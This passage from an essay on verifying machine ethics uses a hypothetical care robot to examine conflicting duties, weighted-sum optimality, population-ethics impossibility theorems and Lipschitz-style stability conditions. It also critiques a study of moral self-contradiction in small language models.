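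Beirlaen prefers Williams's description of such conflicts, and suggests that it may avoid known problems with restricting agglomeration. This description does block the argument about the fleet. If Agamemnon's duties are to further the expedition and not to kill his daughter, he can infer a duty to further the expedition or sink the fleet, and combine it with the duty not to kill her. But to infer a duty to sink the fleet, he would also need it to be a truth of logic that he can't further the expedition without killing her, and it is only a fact about his situation.

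Designers can also avoid contradictions by using defeasible rules, which other rules can override. The care robot might have a rule that it should normally keep a patient's secrets, and a higher-priority rule that it should tell the doctor if a missed dose is dangerous. Before it accepts what one rule recommends, it checks whether a higher-priority rule applies and recommends the opposite. If it knows only that the patient wants secrecy, it concludes that it should keep quiet. If it then learns that the medicine is for a serious heart condition, it withdraws that conclusion and tells the doctor, so it never accepts both recommendations at once.

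Another approach is to build the circumstances into the obligation. Loewer and Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* discusses logics in which O(A/B) means that A ought to be the case given B. One of these logics, by the philosopher David Lewis, ranks possible worlds from better to worse. Roughly, O(A/B) is true if A holds in the best of the worlds where B holds. The robot can then have a duty to keep quiet given that the patient asks for secrecy, and a duty to speak given that the patient asks for secrecy and the missed dose is dangerous. These duties are consistent because the best worlds where the patient asks for secrecy may be ones where the missed dose is harmless.

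Defeasible rules complicate verification because a new fact can remove a conclusion that already followed, which never happens in classical logic. A proof that the robot keeps a secret in one situation may stop applying once the robot learns something else, so the verifier has to consider every combination of facts that could trigger an overriding rule.

Priorities also need a fallback for ties. Drechsler and Plump's system leaves ties undecided, which may be fine if a person is available to choose. If a robot had to choose between two dying patients with equal claims, picking one at random would be better than doing nothing.

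A designer who agreed with Williams would want more than a ranking of the rules, because a ranking determines what the robot does but not what it owes the person who loses out. For instance, after breaking a confidence, the robot could tell the patient what it had done and why.

### Do language models contradict themselves?

A language model doesn't usually derive its answers from a list of axioms, so one contradiction won't lead it to assert everything. Its answers can still contradict one another, however. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested for such contradictions and reported rates of up to 78%.

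Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia asks for her husband every morning. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The others concern library funding, a hospital budget and an employee who faces dismissal. For each scenario, they wrote nine questions. Three reflected deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; three reflected utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes; and three reflected virtue ethics, which considers the agent's character. None of the questions named these schools.

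Three models answered all 36 questions. Human annotators and agents built on Google's Gemini model translated the answers into modal logic, a family of logics for necessity, possibility and obligation. The researchers then compared each model's three answers for the same scenario and school in pairs to look for contradictions.

This gives nine pairs for each scenario and school, three from each model. The 78% figure is seven of the nine pairs for the deontological questions about the woman with dementia. The other two schools had one conflict in 18 pairs on the same scenario. Across the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. Nine were for deontology, seven for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, don't match the rows above them, which give 19% and 8%. The pairs aren't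 independent, since one odd answer out of three can create two conflicts.

The models were Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, small open models with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show how often frontier systems contradict themselves.

It may not be much evidence about these models either, because some of the contradictions seem to come from the translation. All three of Llama's conflicts about the woman with dementia have the same source. Each answer ends by saying that the right choice "depends on" several things, which include the child's motivations and the consequences in one answer, and the motivations and the mother's needs in another. The translators rendered "depends on" as "if and only if", and the analysis treated the results as incompatible definitions of moral correctness. But someone who says that the price of a house depends on its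 size, and later that it depends on its location, hasn't contradicted herself, and even the "if and only if" versions could all be true at once.

GPT-OSS-20B's two conflicts come closer to inconsistency. According to one answer, a strict Kantian ethic forbids every lie, while according to another, Kantian ethics can permit a lie to someone who lacks the capacity to understand the truth. These statements clash, but they are about what Kantians believe, and all three of the model's answers to the question itself favour the comforting lie.

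One of those answers also describes a conflict between the duty to tell the truth and the duty to spare the mother distress. The translators recorded the two duties as incompatible, so accepting both produces a contradiction. Williams denied that accepting conflicting duties is contradictory, and a model's answer that accepts both may just describe a real dilemma.

The three versions of a question can also differ in substance, although Nokhiz and colleagues describe them as differing only in surface phrasing. One of the dementia questions asks whether it is right to lie, and another asks whether it is right to tell the truth. Among the utilitarian questions about the library, one states that funding small rural branches would do more good than adding convenience for city users, and another states that an even split would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should answer these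 two differently because the expected outcomes differ. The one conflict recorded for the library questions also depends on the translation, because Llama called funding the small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translators made it an obligation.

Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translating answers into logic can lose nuance, especially with hedged answers, and that their questions may contain unintended cues. They still conclude that a model must be internally coherent before it can be aligned with human values. That may be right, but this evidence for incoherence is weak.

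Their method can also miss real reversals. On the deontological questions about the library, Llama first recommended favouring the busy branches over an even split, then recommended an even split and described favouring the busy branches as a form of discrimination, and then returned to its first recommendation. The study records no conflicts among these three answers. Comparing the recommended options would have caught the reversal without modal logic.

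## When is an ethical decision optimal?

An ethical decision is optimal when no available option scores better by the ethical standard the agent's designers gave it. An agent can fail to meet this requirement even if its principles never contradict one another. Upreti and colleagues score each option by its expected utility, which is the average of its utilities across the possible contexts, weighted by how probable each context is.

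### The formula and what it needs

The formula sums P(c) × P(e|c) × u(a|c,e) over every contextual fact c and every ethical principle e, so every principle can count in every context.

When Upreti and colleagues state optimality as a theorem, however, they use a shorter formula, with D for the decision:

Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × U(D,Eᵢ)

The shorter formula uses a single index for both facts and principles, so it pairs each fact with just one principle. The two formulas can therefore give different decisions for the care robot. Under the double sum, alerting the doctor scores 10p − 4 and waiting scores 0, where p is the probability that the missed dose is dangerous, so the robot alerts when p is above 0.4. Suppose the shorter formula pairs danger with preventing harm, and harmlessness with autonomy. Alerting then scores 10p − 4(1 − p), and the robot overrules the patient when p is above about 0.29, because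 autonomy no longer counts when the dose is dangerous. Upreti and colleagues probably intended the double sum, but anyone verifying the robot needs to know which formula to check.

The probabilities of the facts must also add up to 1. This suits facts that exclude one another, such as the dose being dangerous or harmless. But the hospital example lists "patient in critical condition" and "patient has a history of heart disease", which can both be true. Designers would have to replace these with complete descriptions, such as "critical, with a history of heart disease", for the total to be an expected utility.

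Either formula only defines "optimal". To prove that an agent is optimal, a verifier must show that the agent returns an option with the highest score for every input. That is easy for the care robot, whose program only has to compare 10p − 4 with 0. It is harder for an agent that must find the least bad of many plans or learn an ethically optimal policy from experience.

An optimal decision also requires a best option. Upreti and colleagues ask for utilities that are continuous and bounded, but these conditions don't guarantee that one exists. Suppose the robot may call the doctor at any time after noon, but not at noon itself, and calling t minutes after noon has a utility of 1/(1 + t). This function is continuous and lies between 0 and 1. But every permitted time has an earlier, better one, so no time is best. If the robot could call at any time from noon to one o'clock inclusive, noon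 would be best.

A finite list of options avoids the problem, whether or not the utilities are continuous, because at least one option always has the highest score. Most real controllers choose from a finite list of commands, so the gap probably matters less in practice than it does for the theorem.

### How much the weights matter

At p = 0.6, alerting scores 10 × 0.6 − 4 = 2, so the robot alerts. If the designers double the weight on autonomy, overruling the patient subtracts 8 points, alerting scores −2, and the robot waits. Each decision is optimal under the weights that produced it. Doubling the weight raises the threshold for alerting from p = 0.4 to p = 0.8, and in both versions even a tiny change in p across the threshold flips the decision.

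Upreti and colleagues express such weights as a number αⱼ for each principle, which multiplies that principle's utility. They say that the utilities can come from stakeholders' priorities or from data, and that the system can adjust the weights to the context. But whenever p is above 0, some positive weight on autonomy makes alerting optimal and a larger one makes waiting optimal. If the designers could choose the weight after seeing the case, they could call either decision optimal. The designers therefore need to fix the weights, or a rule for adjusting them, before anyone checks the agent.

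### The compromise that never wins

Upreti and colleagues hope that weighing several objectives will stop any one principle from having too much influence. A weighted sum can do the opposite. Suppose a care home can monitor a frail resident in three ways, with the following scores for safety and privacy:

- Cameras in every room: (10, 0)
- A motion sensor: (4, 4)
- No monitoring: (0, 10)

Let w be the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on privacy. The cameras score 10w, the sensor scores 4, and no monitoring scores 10 − 10w. The sensor beats the cameras only if w is below 0.4, and it beats no monitoring only if w is above 0.6, so no value of w gives it the highest score. But neither of the other options is better than the sensor on both principles.

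Tossing a coin between cameras and no monitoring gives an expected score of (5, 5), which is better than the sensor on both principles. If only the averages matter, this is a reasonable defence of weighted sums, which reject the sensor. But the resident has to live with the result of the toss, which will leave them with either no privacy or no safety.

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) survey methods for training agents on several rewards at once. They warn that a linear weighted sum may fail to capture the behaviour people intended, and describe non-linear alternatives. One is the Nash social welfare function, the nth root of the product of n scores. The sensor gets √(4 × 4) = 4 and the other two options get 0, so the sensor wins, and it would still win if the designers doubled every privacy score.

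However, this function doesn't work with negative scores like the care robot's −4. Designers could add a constant to make every score positive, but this can change which option scores highest. Adding 10 to every score in the monitoring example gives the sensor √(14 × 14) = 14 and the other two options √(20 × 10), or about 14.1, so the sensor loses again.

### Pareto optimality and strict priorities

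An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good on every principle and better on at least one. Checking this doesn't require deciding how much privacy is worth a unit of safety. Any option that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal. It is therefore worth proving that an agent only picks Pareto optimal options, because picking any other option is a mistake whatever the right positive weights are.

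Pareto optimality rules out few options. All three monitoring options are Pareto optimal, and so are both of the care robot's options unless p is exactly 0, because alerting is better for preventing harm and waiting is better for autonomy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice among Pareto-optimal policies "fundamentally underdetermined".

One way to make that choice is to consult the user. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies, follows one and watches how the user reacts. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to another policy. Most current methods of this kind are efficient only with two to four objectives, whereas the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values would require ten.

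A strict priority, or lexical, ordering ranks the principles as Drechsler and Plump do and uses a lower principle only to break ties. As in their ranking, a tiny risk can determine the decision. If preventing harm comes first and the robot compares expected scores, it overrules the patient even when the chance of danger is one in a million. No finite weight would have quite this effect. If the designers multiplied the harm score by k, alerting would score higher only when 10kp was above 4, and for any k, a small enough p makes this false.

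Designers can also set a minimum score for each principle and then maximise among the options that meet every minimum. The rules give different results in the monitoring example.

| Rule | What it selects | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Cameras or no monitoring, depending on the weights | A rate of exchange between the principles |
| Pareto optimality | Any of the three | Only a ranking of the options by each principle |
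| Strict priority | Cameras if safety comes first, no monitoring if privacy does | An order of importance |
| Minimum of 3 on each principle, then a weighted sum | The sensor | The minimums and the weights |
| Nash social welfare | The sensor | A zero point for each principle |

### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

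The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a more precise argument, with an example from Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the original legal career is not better than the musical career, worse than it, or equally good. Utilities are numbers, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal, so no utility function can represent this comparison.

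Some philosophers reply that one career is better or the careers are exactly equal, and people just can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, like "bald". Ruth Chang thinks the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The vagueness view suggests specifying a range of weights. The designers might accept any weight on autonomy from the original to double the original, and require the care robot to choose an option that is best under every weight in that range. The robot should then wait when p is below 0.4 and alert when p is above 0.8. Between those values, the specification does not determine which option the robot should choose.

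If the options really are incommensurable, designers can use a weaker standard that requires the agent to choose an option that no other option is better than. Confusingly, the economist Amartya Sen calls this "maximization". His "optimization" requires an option at least as good as every other, and neither of Raz's two careers is at least as good as the other.

The weaker standard is known to permit a series of choices that leaves someone worse off. She might choose music over law, then swap to a legal career slightly worse than the one she rejected, and then to a musical career slightly worse than the one she started with. Broome answers that when she chose music over law, she also chose it over any worse legal career, so she shouldn't now take one unless she repudiates her earlier choice. For a machine, a simple version might be a rule against accepting anything worse than an option it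 has already turned down. A verifier would have to check this rule over whole sequences of choices, because no single swap breaks the weaker standard.

Preference data may hide incommensurability. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply this data for AI systems usually have to pick one of two alternatives and can't answer that the two are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that a person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may not have preferred either city. An agent trained to fit such choices with a utility function would rank the two cities anyway.

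### Actions that no benefit can justify

Deontologists object to maximising itself. They hold that some actions, such as killing a patient to give his organs to five others, are wrong even when they would have the best results. A weighted sum never rules an action out completely, because a large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty.

If designers gave killing an enormous negative utility, a robot might kill one patient to stop somebody else from killing two. Penalizing only the robot's own killings helps somewhat, but the robot might still kill one patient today if it expected to kill two tomorrow otherwise.

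A better approach is to remove the forbidden options first and maximise over the rest. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a conceptual framework that does this. A "deontic guard" filters out actions that break non-negotiable constraints, and a second component then decides whether a utilitarian or a virtue-based policy should choose among the remaining actions. An optimal decision is then the best of the permitted options, and a verifier can still prove that a decision is optimal in this sense.

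The filter may leave few actions to choose between. If it forbids breaking a patient's confidence, the care robot can only wait, and waiting is optimal even when the missed dose is certain to be dangerous. Designers also have to choose an acceptable level of risk. Almost any car journey has some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a filter that removed every action with such a chance would stop an ambulance from responding to emergencies. It is hard to see how designers could set that level without weighing harms against benefits.

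### Which moral theory sets the score?

Designers may not know which moral theory is right. Suppose they are 70% confident in a theory that gives alerting a score of 2 and 30% confident in one that gives it −6, and both theories give waiting a score of 0. The weighted average for alerting is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so the robot waits. But the size of the second theory's units is arbitrary. Halving all its scores would leave its ranking of actions unchanged, yet the average would rise to 0.5 and the robot would alert.

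Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, finds a version of this exchange-rate problem in more elaborate proposals, including a "parliament" in which moral theories vote. He also thinks some exchange rates, such as one between total and average wellbeing, make no conceptual sense. A rate that seemed reasonable for today's population might make the total far outweigh the average if the population became much larger. Designers could avoid exchange rates by following whichever theory they think most probable, but they would then ignore a theory they thought 49% likely, even if the action would be catastrophic according to that theory.

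### Impossible rankings of populations

Some decisions affect how many people will exist, and population ethics is the study of how to compare their outcomes. An agent that ranks these outcomes by total welfare is committed to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better.

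The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations satisfies certain plausible conditions together. Eckersley presents a simple one with four conditions, which assume that other things are equal:

1. **Quality.** There is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
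2. **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
3. **Inequality aversion.** For any group of well-off people, there is a larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same welfare, at any chosen level in between.
4. **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

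To see the conflict, suppose that 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes. Suppose also that a million badly off people are enough for inequality aversion, and that welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 are all very low.

| Population | Compared with the row above | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | | |
| 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
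| 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |

The last population is therefore better than the first. But by the quality condition, the first is at least as good as the last.

A utility function assigns each population a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle like this one and must violate at least one of the four conditions. A person verifying an agent could still prove that it maximises the function, but would know in advance that the function ranks some populations in a way most people would reject.

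Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that allocate doctors' time or control weapons. He thinks these systems shouldn't use an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from human feedback wouldn't solve the problem if the result were still a complete ranking.

A hospital scheduler, however, will never have to choose between a thousand very happy people and a million whose lives are barely worth living. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers whether, given the actual facts about the climate, all the rival theories might favour the same policy. They could also agree on many hospital decisions. Eckersley answers that the same tensions exist in small decisions, and that a chain of small decisions can violate constraints people care about. This seems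 possible, but he doesn't show it happening in a real system.

Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* discusses using strict priorities between goods to escape Arrhenius's theorems, which assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Someone might deny this assumption on the grounds that no length of life as a contented oyster would be as good as Haydn's life. If goods such as love and autonomy take strict priority over mild pleasure, adding pleasant days to the oyster's life never makes it as good as Haydn's. Thornley shows that a ranking with such priorities satisfies all the conditions of Arrhenius's favoured theorem, and he argues that denying the assumption also makes inequality aversion doubtful.

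But Thornley also proves versions of the theorems about risky options, which don't need the assumption. Roughly, they require that a slightly higher risk of a loss for one person can be worth taking if it brings large enough gains for others. A strict priority for love and autonomy doesn't allow any increase in the risk to those goods, however small, for gains only in mild pleasure. An agent that maximises expected utility nearly always chooses between risky options, so these versions apply to it.

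Eckersley's remedy is to let the objective be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In a circle like the one above, at least two comparisons would have to be unranked, because if only one were, the others would determine its ranking. Alternatively, the objective could give a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any definite ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, for a circle of n steps, at least one probability of violation must be 1/n or more.

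Uncertainty doesn't satisfy the conditions, however. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a theorem with five conditions without assuming that all populations are comparable. A ranking that doesn't compare two populations fails any condition that requires one to be at least as good as the other. Arrhenius also argues that denying that "better than" is transitive wouldn't help, because his theorems can be restated in terms of what one ought to choose, which produces a moral dilemma in which every available action is forbidden.

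Still, an agent with an uncertain objective can avoid acting on a ranking that its designers have little reason to trust. One rule Eckersley suggests is that the agent take the action most likely to be best if it leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. A verifier could check that an agent follows this rule. The care robot would need to ask someone other than the doctor, since asking the doctor would reveal what the patient wanted kept secret.

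## Should similar situations always get similar decisions?

The care robot alerts the doctor only when p, the chance that the missed dose is dangerous, is above 0.4. So it would keep a patient's secret at p = 0.39 and reveal it at p = 0.41, although the two situations are almost the same. This seems to break the old rule of treating like cases alike. Two of the five properties that Upreti and colleagues propose are mathematical versions of that rule. But one of them, on its most natural reading, excludes almost any agent that makes definite decisions, unless the agent makes the same decision in every situation.

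### Like cases and nearly like cases

R. M. Hare thought the rule was built into moral language. Price (2018) writes in *Hare, Richard Mervyn (1919–2002)* that, for Hare, moral statements differ from simple commands because they invoke universal principles that apply to all similar cases. If a nurse says that the robot ought to tell the doctor about Mr Hughes, she has to say the same about anyone else in the same relevant circumstances. To make an exception for Mrs Lane, she has to point to a difference between the cases other than who is involved. Philosophers call this requirement universalizability.

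The robot's rule, "Alert whenever p is above 0.4", satisfies universalizability because it applies to every patient and doesn't single out any of them. Universalizability requires the same decision only in cases that are alike in every relevant respect, and cases with different values of p differ in a relevant respect.

Upreti and colleagues ask for more, since they want nearly identical contexts to get nearly the same treatment. Their theorem on ethical consistency applies this to the agent's priorities:

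‖P(E|C₁) − P(E|C₂)‖ ≤ L × d(C₁, C₂)

Here d is the distance between two contexts, the left-hand side is the difference between the agent's weights on its principles in those contexts, and L is a fixed number. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. Suppose an agent gives preventing harm a weight of 0.70 and autonomy 0.30 in one context, and 0.65 and 0.35 in another. The difference between these weights is 0.05 by a standard measure (half the sum of the absolute differences). If the contexts are 0.1 apart, this pair satisfies the condition for any L of at least 0.5.

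Their theorem on robustness makes the same demand of decisions. If P(C) and P(C′) are the probabilities of the contextual facts before and after a small change, then

|F(D|C) − F(D|C′)| ≤ K × |P(C) − P(C′)|

where F is the "decision function" for a decision D, and K is again a fixed number.

Computer scientists had already used a condition like this to define fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires that two people's chances of each outcome differ by at most d(x, y), the distance between them for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers call this condition individual fairness. The paper gives the example of a credit card company reported to have used data on people's income and shopping to choose which cards to show them. The paper compares individuals because such a company could show good offers to every group at the same rate,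 a common safeguard, while deliberately picking the wrong members of one group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects individual fairness to Aristotle's conception of "justice as consistency".

The definition is about chances because definite yes-or-no answers would make it nearly useless. Suppose 101 loan applicants have credit scores from 0 to 100, and the distance between neighbours is 0.01. If the bank gives definite answers, neighbours must get the same one, because a yes and a no differ by 1, which is more than 0.01. All 101 applicants must then get the same answer. If the bank decides by lottery, the chance of a loan can rise by one percentage point at each step, from 0% to 100%.

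The condition doesn't determine whom the bank should favour. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everybody the same chances always satisfies it, so they ask for the classifier that best serves the vendor's aims among those that meet the condition. Stability alone doesn't determine what a robot should do either, since a robot that never tells the doctor anything is perfectly stable.

### Why a decisive agent has to jump

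The care robot gives harm and autonomy weights that do not change from patient to patient, so it satisfies the condition on priorities even when L is 0, the strictest case. Whether it satisfies the condition on decisions depends on F, which Upreti and colleagues do not specify.

The condition holds with K = 10 if F is the expected utility of alerting. That utility is 10p − 4, so it changes by 10 points per unit of p. Between p = 0.39 and p = 0.41, the utility rises by only 0.2, from −0.1 to 0.1.

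But the property is supposed to be about decisions. Let F be 1 if the robot alerts and 0 if it waits. F then changes by 1 while p changes by 0.02, so K must be at least 50. Comparing p = 0.399 with p = 0.401 raises this minimum to 500, and comparing 0.3999 with 0.4001 raises it to 5,000. The gap can be arbitrarily small, so no finite K is large enough.

The trouble doesn't come from expected utility. In topology, a continuous function from a connected space to a set of separate values is constant. A space is connected, roughly, if it is all in one piece, like the range of values of p from 0 to 1. The argument for this range is short:

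1. Suppose the robot waits at p = 0 and alerts at p = 1, and suppose that at every value of p, a small enough change leaves its decision the same.
2. Let s be the highest point such that the robot waits at every value below s.
3. If the robot waits at s, it also waits slightly above s, so s was not the highest such point.
4. If it alerts at s, it also alerts slightly below s, where it was supposed to wait.
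5. Both options at s are impossible, so no such robot exists.

The argument is the same whether the robot applies a strict ranking of principles, a Kantian test or a list of rules from a hospital committee.

An agent can avoid the problem if its contexts have gaps between them, like the coarse facts that Fisher, Dennis and Webster's agents reason with. With finitely many contexts, there is a smallest gap, so every decision rule satisfies the condition for some K. But the jump still happens, now in the step that turns a sensor reading into a coarse fact. A verifier who checks only the decision-making part would miss it.

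The jump may matter less than it seems. At p = 0.41, alerting is better than waiting by just 0.1 points, so a robot that wrongly waited would lose very little. In general, if the robot's estimate of p is off by e, it loses at most 10e points, because it can choose wrongly only when the true p is within e of the threshold. A verifier could prove this bound for the original robot without modifying it. For many purposes this is probably the better specification of robustness, since it limits the harm from a small input error rather than the change in behaviour.

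This may not satisfy the patients. The scores for alerting and waiting are nearly equal at the threshold only because the health benefit and the loss of autonomy nearly cancel out. For the patient at 0.41, having her secret revealed is very different from having it kept.

### The price of a smoother rule

The robot can make the decisions themselves stable by choosing at random, with a probability of alerting that changes gradually with p. Suppose it alerts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(10p − 4))). The slope of this curve peaks at 2.5, when p = 0.4, so the condition on decisions holds with K = 2.5 if F is the probability of alerting.

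| p | Better option | Chance of alerting | Expected loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | 2% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | Wait | 12% | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | Neither | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | Alert | 73% | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | Alert | 88% | 0.24 |
| 1 | Alert | 99.8% | 0.01 |

At p = 0.6, alerting is better by 2 points, but the robot waits about 12% of the time, which lowers its average score by 0.24 points. Even when it is certain that the missed dose is dangerous, the robot waits in about one in 400 cases.

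A different curve can do only slightly better. At p = 0.4, any rule must give at least one option a chance of 50% or more. If the slope never exceeds 2.5, that option still has a chance of at least 25% when p is 0.1 higher or lower. On one side, it is the worse option by 1 point, so the expected loss there is at least 0.25. Doubling the permitted slope halves this minimum loss, but only a sharp threshold removes it. Dwork and colleagues also find a trade-off between fairness and utility in their setting.

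The framework of Upreti and colleagues has the agent take the action with the highest expected utility in one place, and in another pick actions at random, with probabilities that reflect their "ethical relevance". If the contexts vary continuously and the best action isn't always the same, no agent can satisfy both the optimality theorem and the robustness theorem, whether F stands for the agent's choice or its probability of choosing an action. Designers would have to give up or weaken one of the theorems.

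Randomising also raises a moral problem. Two patients at p = 0.5 with identical circumstances have the same chance of exposure, but the robot may reveal one patient's secret and keep the other's. Randomising makes the treatment of nearly identical cases similar by allowing different outcomes in identical ones. For Dwork and colleagues, equal chances count as equal treatment, which seems reasonable for advertisements. But a patient whose doctor never heard about a dangerous missed dose would probably not accept that an equal chance of disclosure was fair treatment.

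Another fix is to give the robot a margin, like the one that stops a thermostat from switching the heating on and off all day. The robot could change its plan from waiting to alerting only when p rises above 0.45, and change back only when p falls below 0.35. Small fluctuations in its estimate would then no longer affect the plan, and the robot would lose at most 0.5 points. But at p = 0.4 the plan depends on whether p was previously higher or lower, so two patients in the same condition can again get different decisions.

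The robot could also refer close cases to a person, as Eckersley suggests for agents with uncertain objectives. If it waits below 0.3, alerts above 0.5 and asks a nurse in between, there are now two jumps, at 0.3 and 0.5. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport explains why this kind of repair can't remove the problem. He considers a driver at a railway crossing who must either wait for the train or cross ahead of it. If the driver resolves to stop whenever he can't make up his mind, he still has to decide whether that is the case.

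Referral still makes the jumps smaller, because asking a nurse is less drastic than telling the doctor. A verifier could also prove that the robot never alerts in one case and waits in another unless their values of p differ by more than 0.2. But referral takes up the nurse's time, and the nurse will also have a threshold.

Lamport mentions that one can avoid the choice by finding something in between. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each. Similarly, the higher p is, the less time the robot could give the patient to reconsider before it tells the doctor. This works when intermediate actions are acceptable, which they aren't at the railway crossing, where the intermediate position is on the tracks.

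### Who sets the distance?

A Lipschitz condition means little without a definition of the distance between two situations. If designers multiply every distance by 10, the smallest L for which an agent meets the condition falls from 5 to 0.5, though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The type of distance also matters, since chances of one in a million and one in a thousand are very close if distance is measured by their difference, but very far apart if it is measured by their ratio.

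Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Their method works with any distance, and they describe it as "agnostic" about whether that distance is correct. Even a good distance does not determine which people a decision favours. If it measures creditworthiness, one advertiser can use it to target people with good credit and another people with bad credit.

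A program that leaves out sensitive facts such as ethnicity when it compares people may still be influenced by them indirectly. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that other facts, such as a postcode, can be closely correlated with ethnicity. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that the right distance between people often won't be a simple function of the features a program has about each person. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions the option of having a human arbiter judge similarity instead.

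Upreti and colleagues don't specify the distance in their consistency theorem, but elsewhere they define one for grouping similar scenarios. It adds up the differences between the entries of two tables, where each entry is a baseline weight multiplied by the priority the agent gives a principle in light of a fact. This distance would be a poor choice for the theorem. If every baseline weight is 1 and nobody rescales the tables, it equals the total difference in the agent's priorities. Two scenarios are then close exactly when the agent has similar priorities in them, so the condition holds with L = 1 for any agent, even an erratic one.

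### When one small fact reverses the verdict

A surgeon who operates without a patient's consent is assaulting her rather than treating her, even though the two situations might differ only in a signature. Similarly, if the care robot's patient says that it may tell the doctor, alerting no longer loses 4 points for autonomy, and the robot should alert whenever p is above 0. A distance that counted how many facts differ would put the situations with and without permission close together, and a stability condition based on it could forbid the right decision.

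Moral particularists think morality is like this in general. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His main claim, the holism of reasons, is that a fact that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that wiping somebody's brow is considerate usually counts in favour of doing it, but not if the person is sweating because he is torturing someone.

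A promise is normally a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if someone extracted it under duress. Dancy treats the absence of duress as an enabling condition, which must hold for the promise to count as a reason but is not itself a reason to keep it. Facts of this kind are a problem for stability because they can remove a reason completely.

Generalists, who think moral judgment depends on principles, can add exceptions for duress and consent to their principles, so the surgeon's case doesn't prove particularism. But whichever side is right, the case shows that simply counting the differences between two situations is a bad way to measure how similar they are.

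Particularism also creates a problem for designers who want to measure how different two situations are by giving each fact a fixed weight and adding up the differences. If holism is true, how much a fact matters depends on the other facts, so no set of fixed weights will work. A distance between whole situations could still exist, but somebody might have to judge each pair separately.

According to Dancy, particularists and their opponents agree that if two cases deserve different verdicts, there must be some relevant difference between them. They disagree about whether the judge must be able to cite a principle, a reason or neither. But Dancy doesn't accept that morality requires similar choices in similar circumstances. His opponents say this requirement distinguishes moral choices from choices between chocolates. He replies that the weight of moral reasons distinguishes them well enough.

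A defender of stability can reply that the distance should count only morally relevant differences, which would put the surgeon's two cases far apart and allow opposite verdicts. But this could make the property circular. Suppose designers set the distance to 0 when two situations have the same right decision and to 1 when they don't. They would then need to know the right decisions, a need that general properties were meant to remove. Even this distance wouldn't exclude the reversed care robot, which alerts only when p is below 0.4, because that robot also treats all cases with the same right decision alike.

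People can often judge similarity without knowing the right decision, though, so the requirement isn't completely circular. Dwork and colleagues describe a cardiology project that uses heart sounds, scans and physicians' reports to find similar patients and help doctors make diagnoses. Two cardiologists could agree that a pair of patients are alike and still disagree about how to treat them. People can agree even more easily that some differences are irrelevant. Someone who doesn't know whether to divert the trolley can still be sure that the answer doesn't depend on which option the question lists first.

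### Do language models change their verdicts with the wording?

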